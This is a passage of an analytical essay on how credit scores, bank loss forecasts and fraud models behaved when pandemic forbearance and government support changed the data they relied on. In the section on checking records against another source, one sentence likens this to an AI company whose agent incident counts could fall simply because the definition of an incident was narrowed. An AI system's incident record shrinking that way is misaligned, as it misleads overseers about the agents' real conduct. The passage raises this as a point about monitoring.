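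An independent test had more mixed results. In *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015) studied more than seven million subprime mortgages made from 2000 to 2006. Within each vintage, they compared neighbouring score groups by the share of loans that went two years without falling 90 days behind. Among low scorers, the gap between groups shrank in later vintages, but not after they controlled for loan-to-value ratio, documentation, house prices and unemployment. They attribute this to lenders increasingly accepting riskier terms from borrowers with higher scores, which cancelled part of the advantage of a high score.

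The adjusted result is weaker evidence than it looks, because this kind of gap widens when defaults rise, even if the score ranks borrowers no better. Doubling the odds of default, for example, widens the gap between default rates of 5% and 10% from 5 points to 8.7. This also makes the shrinking of the unadjusted gap more worrying. Scores seem to have kept most of their ranking power, but subprime lenders that relied on the score alone lost some of it.

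In July 2009, three years after lenders made the first loans in the sample, VantageScore advised lenders to raise their cut-offs and use its latest table of default rates. Its chief executive also objected when the FDIC proposed to define subprime loans partly by credit score. American Banker's *Borrower Behavior Shifts Impact Credit Score Values* quotes his warning that regulators should be careful "not to lock in the risk".

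Scores fell as missed payments reached people's credit files. According to FICO, about 50 million people lost more than 20 points between 2008 and 2009, and nearly 21 million of them lost more than 50.

### How forbearance changed the record

In 2020 this link between missed payments and scores broke for millions of borrowers. It happened in stages:

1. Before the pandemic, a lender reported a missed payment to the credit bureaus and the borrower's score fell. Lenders could also report a loan in forbearance as past due.
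2. The CARES Act let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to a year. The government paused payments on its own student loans automatically.
3. If a loan was current when forbearance began, the lender had to keep reporting it as current, whether or not the borrower paid.
4. Scoring formulas therefore treated months without payment as months of regular payment, while any earlier missed payments receded into the past.

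Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, describe these reporting rules and note that some loans that were already late were also marked "current". Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same in *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), published on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. About 8% of the mortgages that entered forbearance by May 2020 were already delinquent. The companies that collect the payments relabelled most of these as current, often without receiving any money, and left about 30% marked as delinquent.

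Forbearance was a poor substitute for the missing delinquency data because 30 to 40% of the borrowers in forbearance still made their payment each month.

Between March 2020 and March 2021, the credit scores of mortgage borrowers who had taken forbearance rose by 14 points on average, compared with 7 points for other mortgage borrowers. Those who started below 620 gained 57 points. *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), which reported these figures, warned that scores might become less useful for judging creditworthiness.

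The formulas changed too. On 16 May 2020 VantageScore (2020) announced that the codes lenders used for forbearance and deferred payments had moved some people's scores, and that it was adjusting versions 3.0 and 4.0 of its algorithm to minimize any harm. This was reasonable, since a code that had probably indicated trouble in one household now applied to millions at once. But anyone comparing scores from April and June 2020 had to separate changes in borrowers, reporting rules and the formula. Rescoring old files with the formula from before and after the adjustment would at least have isolated the effect of the formula change.

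### Why average scores rose

Goodman and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board concluded that forbearance largely drove the 2020 rise in credit scores. The gains were concentrated among borrowers with the lowest scores, whose delinquencies had fallen most on mortgages and student loans, the two products with mandatory forbearance.

Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), researchers at the Boston Fed, disagreed. In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, they found that the average household score had been flat at about 712, then rose seven points between March and September 2020. They attributed the rise mainly to falling credit card utilization. A ten-percentage-point drop in utilization was associated with a nine-point rise in the score, and falling utilization explained about 30% of the increase for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40 to 45% for the rest.

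Forbearance also protected scores. In 2019, households that missed a first quarter of mortgage payments lost about 11 to 14 points. In 2020, non-paying households in forbearance lost about one point. But these households made up less than 2% of the sample. Even at 2%, if each had lost another 13 points, the average score would have been only 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points lower, and would have risen by 4.14 points between March and June instead of 4.40.

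The New York and Boston findings are compatible because they average over different people. A policy can greatly affect the scores of borrowers in forbearance and still barely move the national average. The two explanations also overlap, because forbearance probably raised some scores indirectly by letting borrowers put mortgage money toward their card balances. Mortgage borrowers who took forbearance cut those balances by 23% in a year, against 15% for others.

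Kowalik and colleagues probably understate the effect of the new reporting rules. They left out student loans, and their estimate of the protection excludes households that were already behind on their mortgage, whose records may have changed most. Their estimated penalty of 13 points also looks low. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) found that, before the pandemic, scores fell by an average of 87 to 171 points when a student loan became 90 days late, depending on the starting score. Kowalik and colleagues inferred missed payments from mortgage balances that had not fallen, so they may have counted households that no lender had reported as late.

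If a late mortgage payment lowered a score by 100 points, mortgage forbearance alone would account for about 2 points of the 4.4-point rise. This estimate is only illustrative, since a late mortgage payment may lower a score by less than a late student loan payment does. Still, falling utilization explains less than half of the rise, so Goodman and colleagues could well be right about the lowest scores.

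### What happened after scores rose

Lenders seem to have been cautious at first. Goodman and colleagues found that applicants in the bottom quarter of scores had less success getting new credit in 2020, even though their scores were rising. That caution either faded or did not fully offset the higher scores. Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* reports that cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 later performed like loans to people with scores 25 points lower, and car loans like those to people with scores 10 points lower. Both shifts are at most half the size of the 2008 shift.

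According to FICO, the odds of repayment at a given score peaked in the first years after the pandemic began, while government support lasted, and then fell back towards their earlier level. A backtest during the pandemic would not have shown that this fall was coming.

Higher scores also distorted the statistics for subprime borrowers. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) found that the subprime share of borrowers fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. They calculated what delinquency on car loans would have been in the third quarter of 2023 if everyone had kept their score from the end of 2019.

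| Group | Share of car-loan balances | Delinquency rate | Share, with 2019 scores | Delinquency rate, with 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
| Near prime | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| Prime | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 3.5% |

The overall rate is 3.5% either way. Subprime delinquency looked alarming partly because many of the better borrowers had moved out of the subprime group. Driscoll and colleagues stress that the 10.4% isn't the true rate either. People with poor scores in 2019 had almost four years to recover, which would have lowered their delinquency even without a pandemic.

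The same figures suggest that scores could still rank borrowers by risk then. Borrowers rated subprime by the more recent scores held 17% of the balances and about 74% of the delinquent debt. With the 2019 scores, a lender would have had to flag 24% of the balances to capture about 72% of the delinquent debt.

### Training models on pandemic data

Lenders that built new models after the pandemic had to decide how to treat data from 2020 and 2021. Suppose two groups of borrowers normally default at a rate of 10%, but one group has federally backed mortgages and forbearance cuts its recorded default rate to 2%. A logistic regression on these data will estimate that having such a mortgage divides the odds of default by 5.4. A lender that uses the model after forbearance ends will approve too many of these borrowers.

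Most lenders dropped the two years or kept them unadjusted, according to Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, while some made improvised adjustments such as giving those years less weight. Model validators and bank examiners disagreed about what to require. Breeden, who works for a modelling firm, proposes an age-period-cohort correction. It first splits the monthly probability P that a loan falls 60 days behind for the first time into three parts:

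ln(P / (1 − P)) = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

F(a) is the effect of the loan's age, G(v) is the quality of its vintage, and H(t) is the effect of conditions in calendar month t, which is the same for every loan. Since a loan's age is the current date minus its start date, the data alone can't fully separate the three trends. Breeden resolves this by assuming that H has no long-run trend, which is reasonable for data covering several recessions.

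The second step fits a credit score while holding F and H fixed:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = F(a) + H(t) + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …

The variables s are facts known when the loan was made, such as the borrower's credit score and debt payments relative to income. The model can also include a constant for each vintage. H(t) absorbs whatever happened to all loans in a given month, so the coefficients c should reflect only differences between borrowers.

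Breeden tested this on Fannie Mae mortgages with logistic regression and boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. He measured ranking by the Gini coefficient (2 × AUROC − 1), which is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. These results are from the full tables in his March 2025 draft.

| Training data | Corrected? | Logistic, tested on 2020–21 | Logistic, tested on 2022–23 | Trees, tested on 2020–21 | Trees, tested on 2022–23 |
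|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | No | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 2018–19 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2020–21 | No | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 2020–21 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The main result is an average gain of about 0.28 in tests on data from 2020 and 2021. The logistic models also gained 0.22 to 0.27 on Freddie Mac loans, none of which Breeden had used for fitting.

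This gain is probably much less useful than it looks. H(t) raises or lowers the risk of every loan in a month equally, so it can't change the ranking of two applicants on the same day. Breeden attributes the gain to better training, but it was just as large for models trained on 2018 and 2019, whose training data included no pandemic months to correct for. A more likely explanation is that the test pooled many months and the corrected models used the actual H(t), which identified the bad months. A lender deciding on an application doesn't have that information.

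The tests on 2022 and 2023 are closer to the problem a lender faces. For models trained on pandemic data, the correction raised the Gini of the boosted trees from 0.42 to 0.52 but did not change that of logistic regression. Dropping the pandemic years and training on uncorrected data from 2018 and 2019 gave Ginis of 0.54 and 0.55. For these mortgages, dropping the data worked at least as well as correcting them. The correction may be more useful to a small lender that can't spare two years of loans.

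The method also can't fix the two-group example, because H(t) is the same for everyone and forbearance affected only one group. Breeden's data may also have included the kind of missed payments that credit files left out. The companies that collect mortgage payments kept reporting loans in forbearance to investors as delinquent, and the pandemic is as clear in his estimate of H(t) as the recessions of 2001 and 2009. His results are therefore little evidence that the method would work on credit-bureau records, which omit those payments.

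### When missed student-loan payments returned

The reporting change lasted longest for federal student loans. After the government marked late loans as current in 2020, the median score of borrowers who had been behind but not in default rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Payments resumed in October 2023, but the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus for another 12 months.

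Serious student-loan delinquencies reappeared in credit files in the first quarter of 2025, when the share of balances at least 90 days late jumped from below 1% to nearly 8%, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). The table compares the average change in scores with the New York Fed's estimates from before the pandemic.

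| Earlier score | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in early 2025 | Average change after a new delinquency, 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 | −87 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 | −143 to −165 |
| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 | −165 to −171 |

More than 2.2 million people saw their credit scores fall by over 100 points. The scoring formula treated a serious delinquency much as it had before the pandemic, but many of these borrowers had probably been missing payments for months before their scores fell. Including defaults, 13.7% of student borrowers were seriously behind, close to the 14.4% of early 2020, which means much of the improvement recorded in between was not real.

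Some of these borrowers have since fallen further behind. About 3.6 million defaulted on federal student loans between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Their average score had dropped from 567 in late 2024 to 476 by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student-loan balances were at least 90 days late, although the rate at which balances became seriously late had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72% (Farrington, *New York Fed*, 2026).

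### Checking the record against another source

An indicator can improve simply because someone has changed the data that goes into it. In 2020, borrowers would have appeared to be getting safer to a lender watching average credit scores or reported delinquencies.

Better evidence was available outside the payment-status field. Boston Fed researchers found borrowers who had stopped paying their mortgages by looking for balances that had stopped falling, and reports to investors still recorded the missed payments. For student loans, New York Fed economists combined credit files with government loan data to estimate a "shadow delinquency rate". By their estimate, 15.6% of balances were at least 30 days late in September 2024, months before the delinquencies appeared in credit files. A company that runs AI agents could similarly compare its incident reports with raw logs of the agents' actions,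 since narrowing the definition of an incident can reduce the number of reports without any change in the agents' behaviour.

The second source has to be independent of the rule that changed the first. The shadow rate fell temporarily in the spring of 2024 because the Education Department reset loans to "current" in its own data once they were more than 90 days late.

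## Bank loss forecasts in 2020

During the pandemic, credit scores made many borrowers look safer than they were, but banks' loss forecasts were at first too high. Given the unemployment of April 2020, models built on earlier recessions forecast mass defaults, which never came. Under new accounting rules, such forecasts immediately reduced profits, so bank managers had to decide within weeks how far to override their models.

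### From an economic forecast to a charge against profits

A bank's allowance, or provision, is its estimate of how much of its lending it won't collect. For a group of similar loans, the basic calculation is

expected loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost in a default × balance owed

The economy affects a bank's loss forecast mainly through the probability of default, which the bank estimates from forecasts of variables such as unemployment, household income and house prices. For example, *Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026) sorts American car loans into eight groups, mainly by credit score and loan size, and estimates how defaults in each group varied with the state's unemployment rate and its change over six months. Given unemployment figures for the next nine quarters, these estimates produce a default rate for each group.

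Banks usually repeat the calculation for several economic scenarios and weight the results. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of credit card balances and loses 80% of the balance in each default.

| | Mild scenario | Severe scenario | Weighted expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of balances that default | 4% | 10% | |
| Expected loss | $320 million | $800 million | |
| Weights at the end of 2019 | 90% | 10% | $368 million |
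| Weights in March 2020 | 40% | 60% | $608 million |

The bank has to add $240 million to its allowance, which cuts that quarter's pre-tax profit by the same amount, even if every customer is still paying. Banks choose the weights largely by judgement. In June 2021 British banks gave their worst scenario weights from 2% to 30%, according to a letter to banks' finance chiefs from the PRA, the British bank supervisor (Saporta, 2021, *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*). Giving that scenario all the weight would have raised provisions by 68% on average.

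For about 40 years, American banks had set money aside only for losses that were already probable and could be estimated. In the 2008 crisis, their write-offs rose faster than their allowances, which did not peak until early 2010. Standard-setters responded by requiring banks to provide for expected losses. The international rule, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018. It requires a bank to cover the next 12 months of expected losses on a healthy loan, and losses over the loan's whole life once its risk has risen significantly. A worse economic forecast can therefore raise provisions in two ways, by increasing the estimated probability of default and by moving more loans onto lifetime coverage. The American rule, CECL, requires banks to cover lifetime losses from the start, and took effect for most large listed banks just before the pandemic.

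Provisions also reduce a bank's capital (Behn and Couaillier, 2023, *Same same but different*), although regulators softened that effect in 2020. Other American companies had until 2023 to adopt CECL, so Canals-Cerdá could compare the two systems. Banks already using CECL raised their allowances faster and by much more than the rest. Meanwhile, write-offs fell further from what were already record lows.

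### A coefficient outside its range

Barnes, Bopst and Driscoll (2025), in *Predicting Credit Card Delinquency Rates*, fitted a simple equation to American data from 2000 to 2019. With everything except unemployment held constant, it reduces to

change in delinquency rate = 0.45 × change in unemployment rate

Delinquency here is the percentage of card balances at least 30 days late. The full equation also included interest rates, total card debt, lending standards and the share of balances owed by people with weaker credit scores. It explained 97% of the variation in delinquency over those two decades.

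Unemployment rose from 3.5% at the start of 2020 to 14.7% in April, so the equation predicts a rise in delinquency of 0.45 × 11.2 = 5.0 percentage points. The delinquency rate had averaged 4.2% over the 20 years and peaked at 7.2%. The equation uses quarterly figures, and the second-quarter unemployment average of about 13% still gives a rise of 4.3 points. Households were also paying down card debt, which lowers the prediction by only about 0.6 points for every $100 billion. Outside forecasters also expected a large rise, and in May 2020 the consultancy McKinsey published *COVID-19 crisis could almost triple US credit-card losses*. Delinquency instead fell to a record low.

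The equation was fitted to data in which quarterly unemployment never exceeded 9.9%, so its prediction at 14.7% is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the form of the model. In a logistic model where each extra point of unemployment multiplies the monthly odds of default by 1.30, as in Lee and Lee's mortgage model, an 11.2-point rise multiplies them by about 19. Some banks' models used state unemployment, which reached 28.5% in Nevada.

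Bad economic forecasts were a separate problem. Before 2020, professional forecasters had never missed the unemployment rate a year ahead by more than about four points on average, but in 2020 they missed it by nine. Yet perfect forecasts would have made the loss predictions worse. When Canals-Cerdá gave his car-loan model the unemployment figures that followed, it predicted a dramatic rise in defaults that did not happen.

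### Why borrowers kept paying

Unemployment had been a good predictor of default because people who lose their jobs usually lose income. In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, deRitis (2020) calls this an omitted variable problem because the models included unemployment but not the income borrowers used to pay their bills. In 2020 the American government sent most adults up to $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, which raised many households' incomes.

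Suppose delinquency depends on the pay that benefits don't replace. If benefits normally replace 40% of lost pay, the coefficient of 0.45 reflects the missing 60%. If they replace 90%, only 10% is missing, a sixth as much, so the coefficient should be 0.075 and the predicted rise shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.8. This is concept drift, and it happened within weeks. Payments to people who had kept their jobs could even have made the relation negative for a while.

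Paused payments also held down delinquency, partly because lenders reported many paused loans as current. *Credit Card Delinquencies Decline and Defaults Remain Resistant to the Pandemic* (Becnel, 2021) credits both federal relief and forbearance for the fall in late card payments. These programmes made the low delinquency hard to interpret. American banks worried that the programmes were only delaying losses, and many did not count the full benefit of government support in their loss allowances. They couldn't know how long the support would last, because Congress kept extending it.

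### Changes that would have reduced the errors

Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, examined why so many banks' card models had made large errors, particularly in 2020. They took monthly records of individual accounts at the largest American card banks from 2008 to 2018 and built models of the type those banks typically used. They then applied the models to 2019 to 2021. Many banks had relied mainly on labour-market figures to represent the economy. Two changes reduced the pandemic errors significantly:

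- adding measures of the economy from outside the labour market
- adjusting the economic inputs so that the model responded to lasting changes rather than temporary swings

Neither change made the models much less accurate before the pandemic, even in the recession that followed the 2008 crisis.

Barnes and colleagues' coefficient gives a rough estimate of the second change's effect. Unemployment averaged about 8.1% over 2020, so with a 12-month average the equation would have predicted a rise of about 2.1 points by December instead of 5.0 in April. The error is much smaller, but the prediction is still in the wrong direction. Smoothing also normally delays the response to a real downturn, so the result for the earlier recession is reassuring. But Sengupta and Wheeler chose their changes knowing what had happened in 2020, so they have yet to show that the changes would help in a different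 kind of shock.

Income is an obvious candidate for the first change, and deRitis recommended it in August 2020. But income data arrive late, and some sources measure income before tax and others after.

When Canals-Cerdá left the economic variables out of a car-loan model fitted on 2001 to 2017 loans, its predictions came much closer to actual defaults in the pandemic. It did almost as well as a model refitted on loans up to 2020, which used outcomes no bank had at the time. He also predicted the next year's credit card write-offs from recent delinquencies and write-offs. Adding unemployment made those predictions more accurate after 2008 but less accurate in 2020.

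Dropping unemployment from the models would therefore be risky. The models without it did well in 2020 because defaults did not rise, and in a recession without government support they would probably react too late. Running models both with and without unemployment seems more useful. A large gap between their forecasts shows how much the forecast depends on the past link between unemployment and defaults, and the bank can then check whether anything has weakened that link.

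### How banks overrode their models

Banks could not quickly replace a broken model. Canals-Cerdá cites an estimate that validating an important model takes about 12 weeks in the United States, and banks publish results every quarter. They used overlays instead, which are adjustments to a model's output based on judgement.

deRitis described two alternatives. A bank could feed the model an "effective unemployment rate" that allowed for benefits, or draw a line between the quarters whose forecasts it trusted. He thought the effective rate might be harder to justify than an open, documented adjustment to the final figure. That seems right, since changing the input makes it look as if the model produced the result by itself.

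Bank managers set the overlays, and banks often formed new committees of senior staff to challenge them. The PRA collected the figures for large British banks, and Saporta published them in the 2021 letter.

| Date | Average effect on modelled losses | Range across banks | Purpose of the largest overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | −9% | below −30% to +73% | To allow for government support, which the models ignored when the outlook worsened |
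| June 2021 | +21% | +7% to +78% | To stop the models from cutting provisions too far when the outlook improved, because past support was still holding down arrears |

The reversal makes sense because, if the economy recovers while support is still suppressing missed payments, a model receives two favourable inputs and predicts very few losses. Barnes and colleagues' equation went from overpredicting the delinquency rate in 2020 to underpredicting it by about 1.3 points on average from early 2023 to late 2024. Undoing the pandemic rise in credit scores raised those predictions by about 0.85 points.

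By June 2022 most British banks had removed most of their Covid overlays from their provisions, but they had added new ones for inflation, which their models generally did not include. Overlays made up about 17% of total provisions, down from 22% a year earlier, according to *Thematic feedback from the 2021/2022 round of written auditor reporting* (Saporta, 2022). The 22% doesn't quite match the table, where overlays add 21% to the modelled figure and so make up about 17% of the total. The two letters may cover different sets of banks.

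Some overlays have lasted much longer. The consultancy d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) reports that some euro-area banks still hold adjustments at 50 to 60% of their pandemic peak. Rabobank's overlay for geopolitical risk grew from €76 million to €128 million during 2025, according to the consultancy Zanders, while ABN AMRO and ING cover that risk through their downside scenarios.

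### Necessary judgement or hidden failure

Supervisors wanted banks to use overlays. In a 2020 statement that The Asian Banker reprinted, the Basel Committee told banks not to apply expected-loss rules mechanically and to allow for government support. Saporta called appropriate overlays "crucial" in both letters. If banks had followed their models, they would have booked losses in 2020 that managers had good reason to doubt, then released too much of their loss provisions in 2021.

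Canals-Cerdá accepts that banks had little choice, but argues that relying heavily on overlays shows a weakness in the system when people most need to trust it. d-fine adds that large overlays let banks manage their reported earnings. A manager who wants to report a higher quarterly profit can release an overlay without changing any model, and outsiders will struggle to prove that the release was unjustified. Banks with different models needed different corrections, so the wide range of overlays across British banks isn't by itself evidence of earnings management.

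More specifically, the PRA complained that banks had weakened their checks to produce the overlays. They relied on improvised data and models outside their normal controls, and some postponed independent reviews to free up staff. Few had worked out which errors were temporary and which were lasting faults in a model, so most had little basis for deciding when to release an overlay. *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* reported that the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England both raised concerns about overlays in late 2023, and the ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) describes many findings sent to individual banks.

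Saporta asked banks to backtest their provisions both with and without overlays. Suppose a model predicts losses of £1,000 million, managers apply an overlay that lowers the forecast by 9%, and the bank loses £400 million. The overlay reduces the error from £600 million to £510 million, so the managers were right to lower the forecast but lowered it far too little. A bank that recorded only the final £910 million could not tell whether the overlay had made the forecast more accurate.

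Banks still can't backtest a model until losses occur, which is partly why British banks' routine monitoring missed the full scale of the problem. Saporta therefore also recommended "operating boundaries", the range of conditions in which a bank expects a model to work. In 2021 the PRA had found only one bank checking which of its models had probably exceeded their limits. That bank compared its current scenarios with those used to build the models, and the models' output with past losses.

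With the boundary set at 9.9% unemployment, the highest rate in Barnes and colleagues' data, this check would have alerted a bank to April 2020's unemployment in early May, before anyone who lost a job in the lockdowns could have fallen 90 days behind. But unemployment was back below 9% by August, while support was still distorting the relation between unemployment and delinquency. At December's rate of 6.7%, well inside the boundary, the equation still predicted delinquency 1.4 points higher than before the pandemic. A bank that removed its overlay as soon as unemployment came back into range would have gone back to relying on a model that was still wrong.

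## Machine-learning and fraud models from 2020 on

The loss models that banks overrode in 2020 were mostly simple equations with a few economic inputs. Banks also used machine-learning models, which find patterns in data without anyone choosing the form of the equation in advance. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of British bank assets. About 35%, or roughly nine, reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

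The survey doesn't measure how large the damage was, because banks could only describe an effect as small or large, and it doesn't identify which models got worse. Bholat and colleagues thought that rising unemployment and forbearance were the likely causes, and noted that traditional models needed recalibrating too. The 35% figure is therefore not evidence that machine-learning models deteriorated more than logistic regression did.

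August 2020 was also too early to judge many credit models, because loans made since the first lockdown had had little time to default and many other borrowers were in forbearance. Some banks that reported no harm may not yet have known whether their models had been affected.

Small banks were also relying more on outside suppliers, whose models are harder for a bank to understand and monitor. If several banks buy the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed to monitor models more continuously instead of validating them only once.

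### How fraud detection differs from credit scoring

A card-fraud model scores each payment as it happens, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. The bank learns the outcomes much faster than in lending, because cardholders usually notice and dispute a fraudulent payment within weeks.

Nobody disputes a payment that the bank has blocked, so the bank never learns whether the payment was legitimate unless it contacts the customer. Similarly, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

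Fraudsters also respond to the model, whereas most borrowers who default weren't trying to beat a score. Fraudsters can try stolen cards on small purchases, see which purchases go through, and make more like them. If they learn to imitate ordinary shopping, the population stability index may barely move while losses grow.

### False alarms during lockdown

Lockdown changed how honest customers shopped. People who had always bought food in person placed their first online orders, and others bought desks and laptops or sent goods to relatives. A fraud model trained on payments from 2019 could treat an unfamiliar shop, a large amount or a new delivery address as a sign of a stolen card.

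Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At its chosen threshold, the bank's fraud model catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest payments. During lockdown, a tenth of honest payments start to look unusual, and the model blocks 5% of those.

| | Payments per day | Share blocked | Payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before lockdown** | | | |
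| Honest | 999,000 | 0.5% | 4,995 |
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| **During lockdown** | | | |
| Honest, usual habits | 899,100 | 0.5% | 4,496 |
| Honest, new habits | 99,900 | 5% | 4,995 |
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |

The model catches as many frauds as before, but false alarms have risen by 90%, so the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent has dropped from 12.3% to 6.9%.

This is concept drift as well as data drift. If ten times as many honest people place a first online grocery order and the number of fraudsters doing so stays the same, such an order becomes about a tenth as likely to be fraudulent.

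The bank could raise its threshold until false alarms fell back to about 5,000 a day, but it would then miss more fraud. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the share of frauds it catches would fall from 70% to about 61%.

The bank would see the jump in blocked payments on the first day, but a real wave of fraud would also cause a jump. To tell a fraud wave from a drop in the model's accuracy, the bank could let through a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise block, which would allow about seven extra frauds a day. After a week it would have let through about 713 payments, of which 49 would turn out to be fraudulent. At the old accuracy it would expect 88, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the difference is far too large to be chance. The bank would still have to wait a few weeks for customers to dispute the frauds. Asking customers about blocked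 payments would be quicker, if enough of them replied.

These numbers are only illustrative. The Bank of England's survey did not report the performance of fraud models separately. Bholat and colleagues give one figure for false alarms, but it predates the pandemic and concerns a related use. Machine learning had helped a large British bank cut false alarms in its money-laundering checks by 70%.

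### Upstart's loans from 2021 and 2022

Upstart is an American company whose models assess applicants for personal and car loans on behalf of banks and credit unions. At the end of 2022, the models used more than 1,500 variables and 44.4 million repayment events, according to the company's annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*). Upstart trains them on every loan it arranges, including those from 2020 and 2021, when government support helped people keep up their payments.

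An internal study by Upstart found that, as of the end of 2021, its model approved 43.4% more borrowers than a traditional model based only on credit scores, at average interest rates 43.2% lower. These figures don't show whether the model was right to approve those borrowers, because most of the losses that would determine this hadn't happened yet.

In 2022 the original lenders kept 30% of the loans, investors bought 60% and Upstart funded the remaining 10%, so others bore most of the risk. Upstart's revenue came mainly from fees. This resembles the subprime arrangement, although Upstart also needed investors to keep buying its loans.

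An outside analyst noticed trouble fairly early. On 22 March 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that David Chiaverini of Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because its 2021 loan pools seemed to be deteriorating faster than those from 2018, 2019 and 2020. He also warned that Upstart's model had never been through a true recession. The comparison with the 2018 and 2019 pools is stronger evidence than the comparison with 2020, because support during the pandemic made the 2020 loans look better.

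The rating agency Morningstar DBRS later published these figures for a pool called 2022-1, whose loans probably date from late 2021 or early 2022.

| Measure | Share of original balance |
|---|---|
| Lifetime loss the agency first expected | 14.65% |
| Loss by February 2024 | 21.11% |
| Balance still outstanding in February 2024 | 38.25% |
| Lifetime loss the agency then expected | 33.75% |

The new loss expectation was 2.3 times the first one and implied that about a third of the remaining balance would be lost too. Three pools from 2021 were also losing more than Morningstar DBRS had expected.

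The agency, not Upstart, made these forecasts, so they test Upstart's model only indirectly. The agency may have relied on the record of earlier Upstart loans, in which case its forecasts too would have been based on data from a favourable period.

Full repayment of a note is weak evidence that the model behind the loans was accurate, because investors can be repaid even when a forecast is badly wrong. The rating agency KBRA (2026) reported that one of those three pools, 2021-5, had repaid all of its $521.5 million of notes by May 2025. In the 2022-1 pool, the lowest class of notes started with protection of 9.5%, according to KBRA. That was less than the loss Morningstar DBRS expected even at the start, so the deal presumably relied on borrowers' interest payments to cover part of the losses.

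The meaning of recorded delinquencies may also have changed. In April 2022 Upstart amended its policy on modifying loans for borrowers with problems such as a temporary loss of income, according to The Capitol Forum's *Seemingly Important Upstart Accounting Change Made Public via KBRA Pre-sale Securitization Report* (2022). If a lender modifies more loans, fewer borrowers may count as late even if they are no better able to repay. Anyone comparing vintages across that date would need to know how many loans Upstart had modified.

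### What Upstart's macro index measures

In March 2023 Upstart launched the Upstart Macro Index, a monthly estimate of how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its loans. A reading of 1.0 means the long-run average, and 1.25 means 25% more defaults. On 3 November 2026 the index stood at 1.53.

Upstart adds the calendar date to its model as an input, compares the model's predictions for different dates, and attributes the difference to the economy. Breeden's correction for pandemic data uses a similar calendar effect. Upstart's model also predicts how borrowers move between stages of delinquency each month, so the company doesn't have to wait the three to five months between a first missed payment and a default.

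Upstart uses its estimates of current conditions to adjust predicted losses, which affect interest rates and approvals. For a borrower whose long-run chance of default is 8%, an index of 1.53 raises the estimate to 12.2%. If the index then falls to 1.20 and stays there, the true chance is 9.6%, so defaults are about 22% lower than the lender assumed. If the index rises instead, the lender has charged too little. The company says it can't accurately forecast these movements.

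The index is useful for recalibration, but it doesn't show whether the economy or the model was to blame for past losses. If borrowers become riskier at the same time for a reason the model's other variables miss, the added risk can look like an effect of the economy. Upstart responds that its thousands of variables control for changes in its borrowers. But more variables help only if they capture the change, and the subprime models failed partly because borrowers changed in ways that nobody had recorded.

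A reading of 1.53 on Upstart's index could mean that the company's customers were in financial difficulty, or that the baseline was too low. Upstart warns that it may revise past values, so an investor who uses the index for monitoring should save each reading as first published.

More recent results look better. In its 2025 annual report, Upstart put the average return on eight recent quarterly vintages at 7.09 percentage points above that of US Treasuries. But a lender can earn a good return with inaccurate default forecasts if it charges enough interest. Comparing predicted with actual defaults for each vintage would be a better test of the forecasts.

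### Whether flexible models cope better with change

Upstart's record can't show whether a simpler model would have done better on the same loans. Kiefer and Mayock compared random forests with a logit on American mortgages, and the random forests usually predicted the number of defaults less accurately. In one test, they left out one year's loans at a time, trained both models on the other years from 2004 to 2016, and gave both the actual later path of house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment. The table shows the error in the predicted number of defaults for home-purchase loans in six of the 13 years.

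| Year left out | Logit | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −7% | +119% |
| 2007 | −4% | +216% |
| 2009 | +32% | +189% |
| 2012 | −1% | +4% |
| 2014 | +28% | −51% |
| 2016 | +5% | −86% |

The logit predicted defaults more accurately than the forest in 11 of the 13 years. But for refinancing loans made in 2015, the logit overpredicted defaults by 563%, while the forest underpredicted them by 16%.

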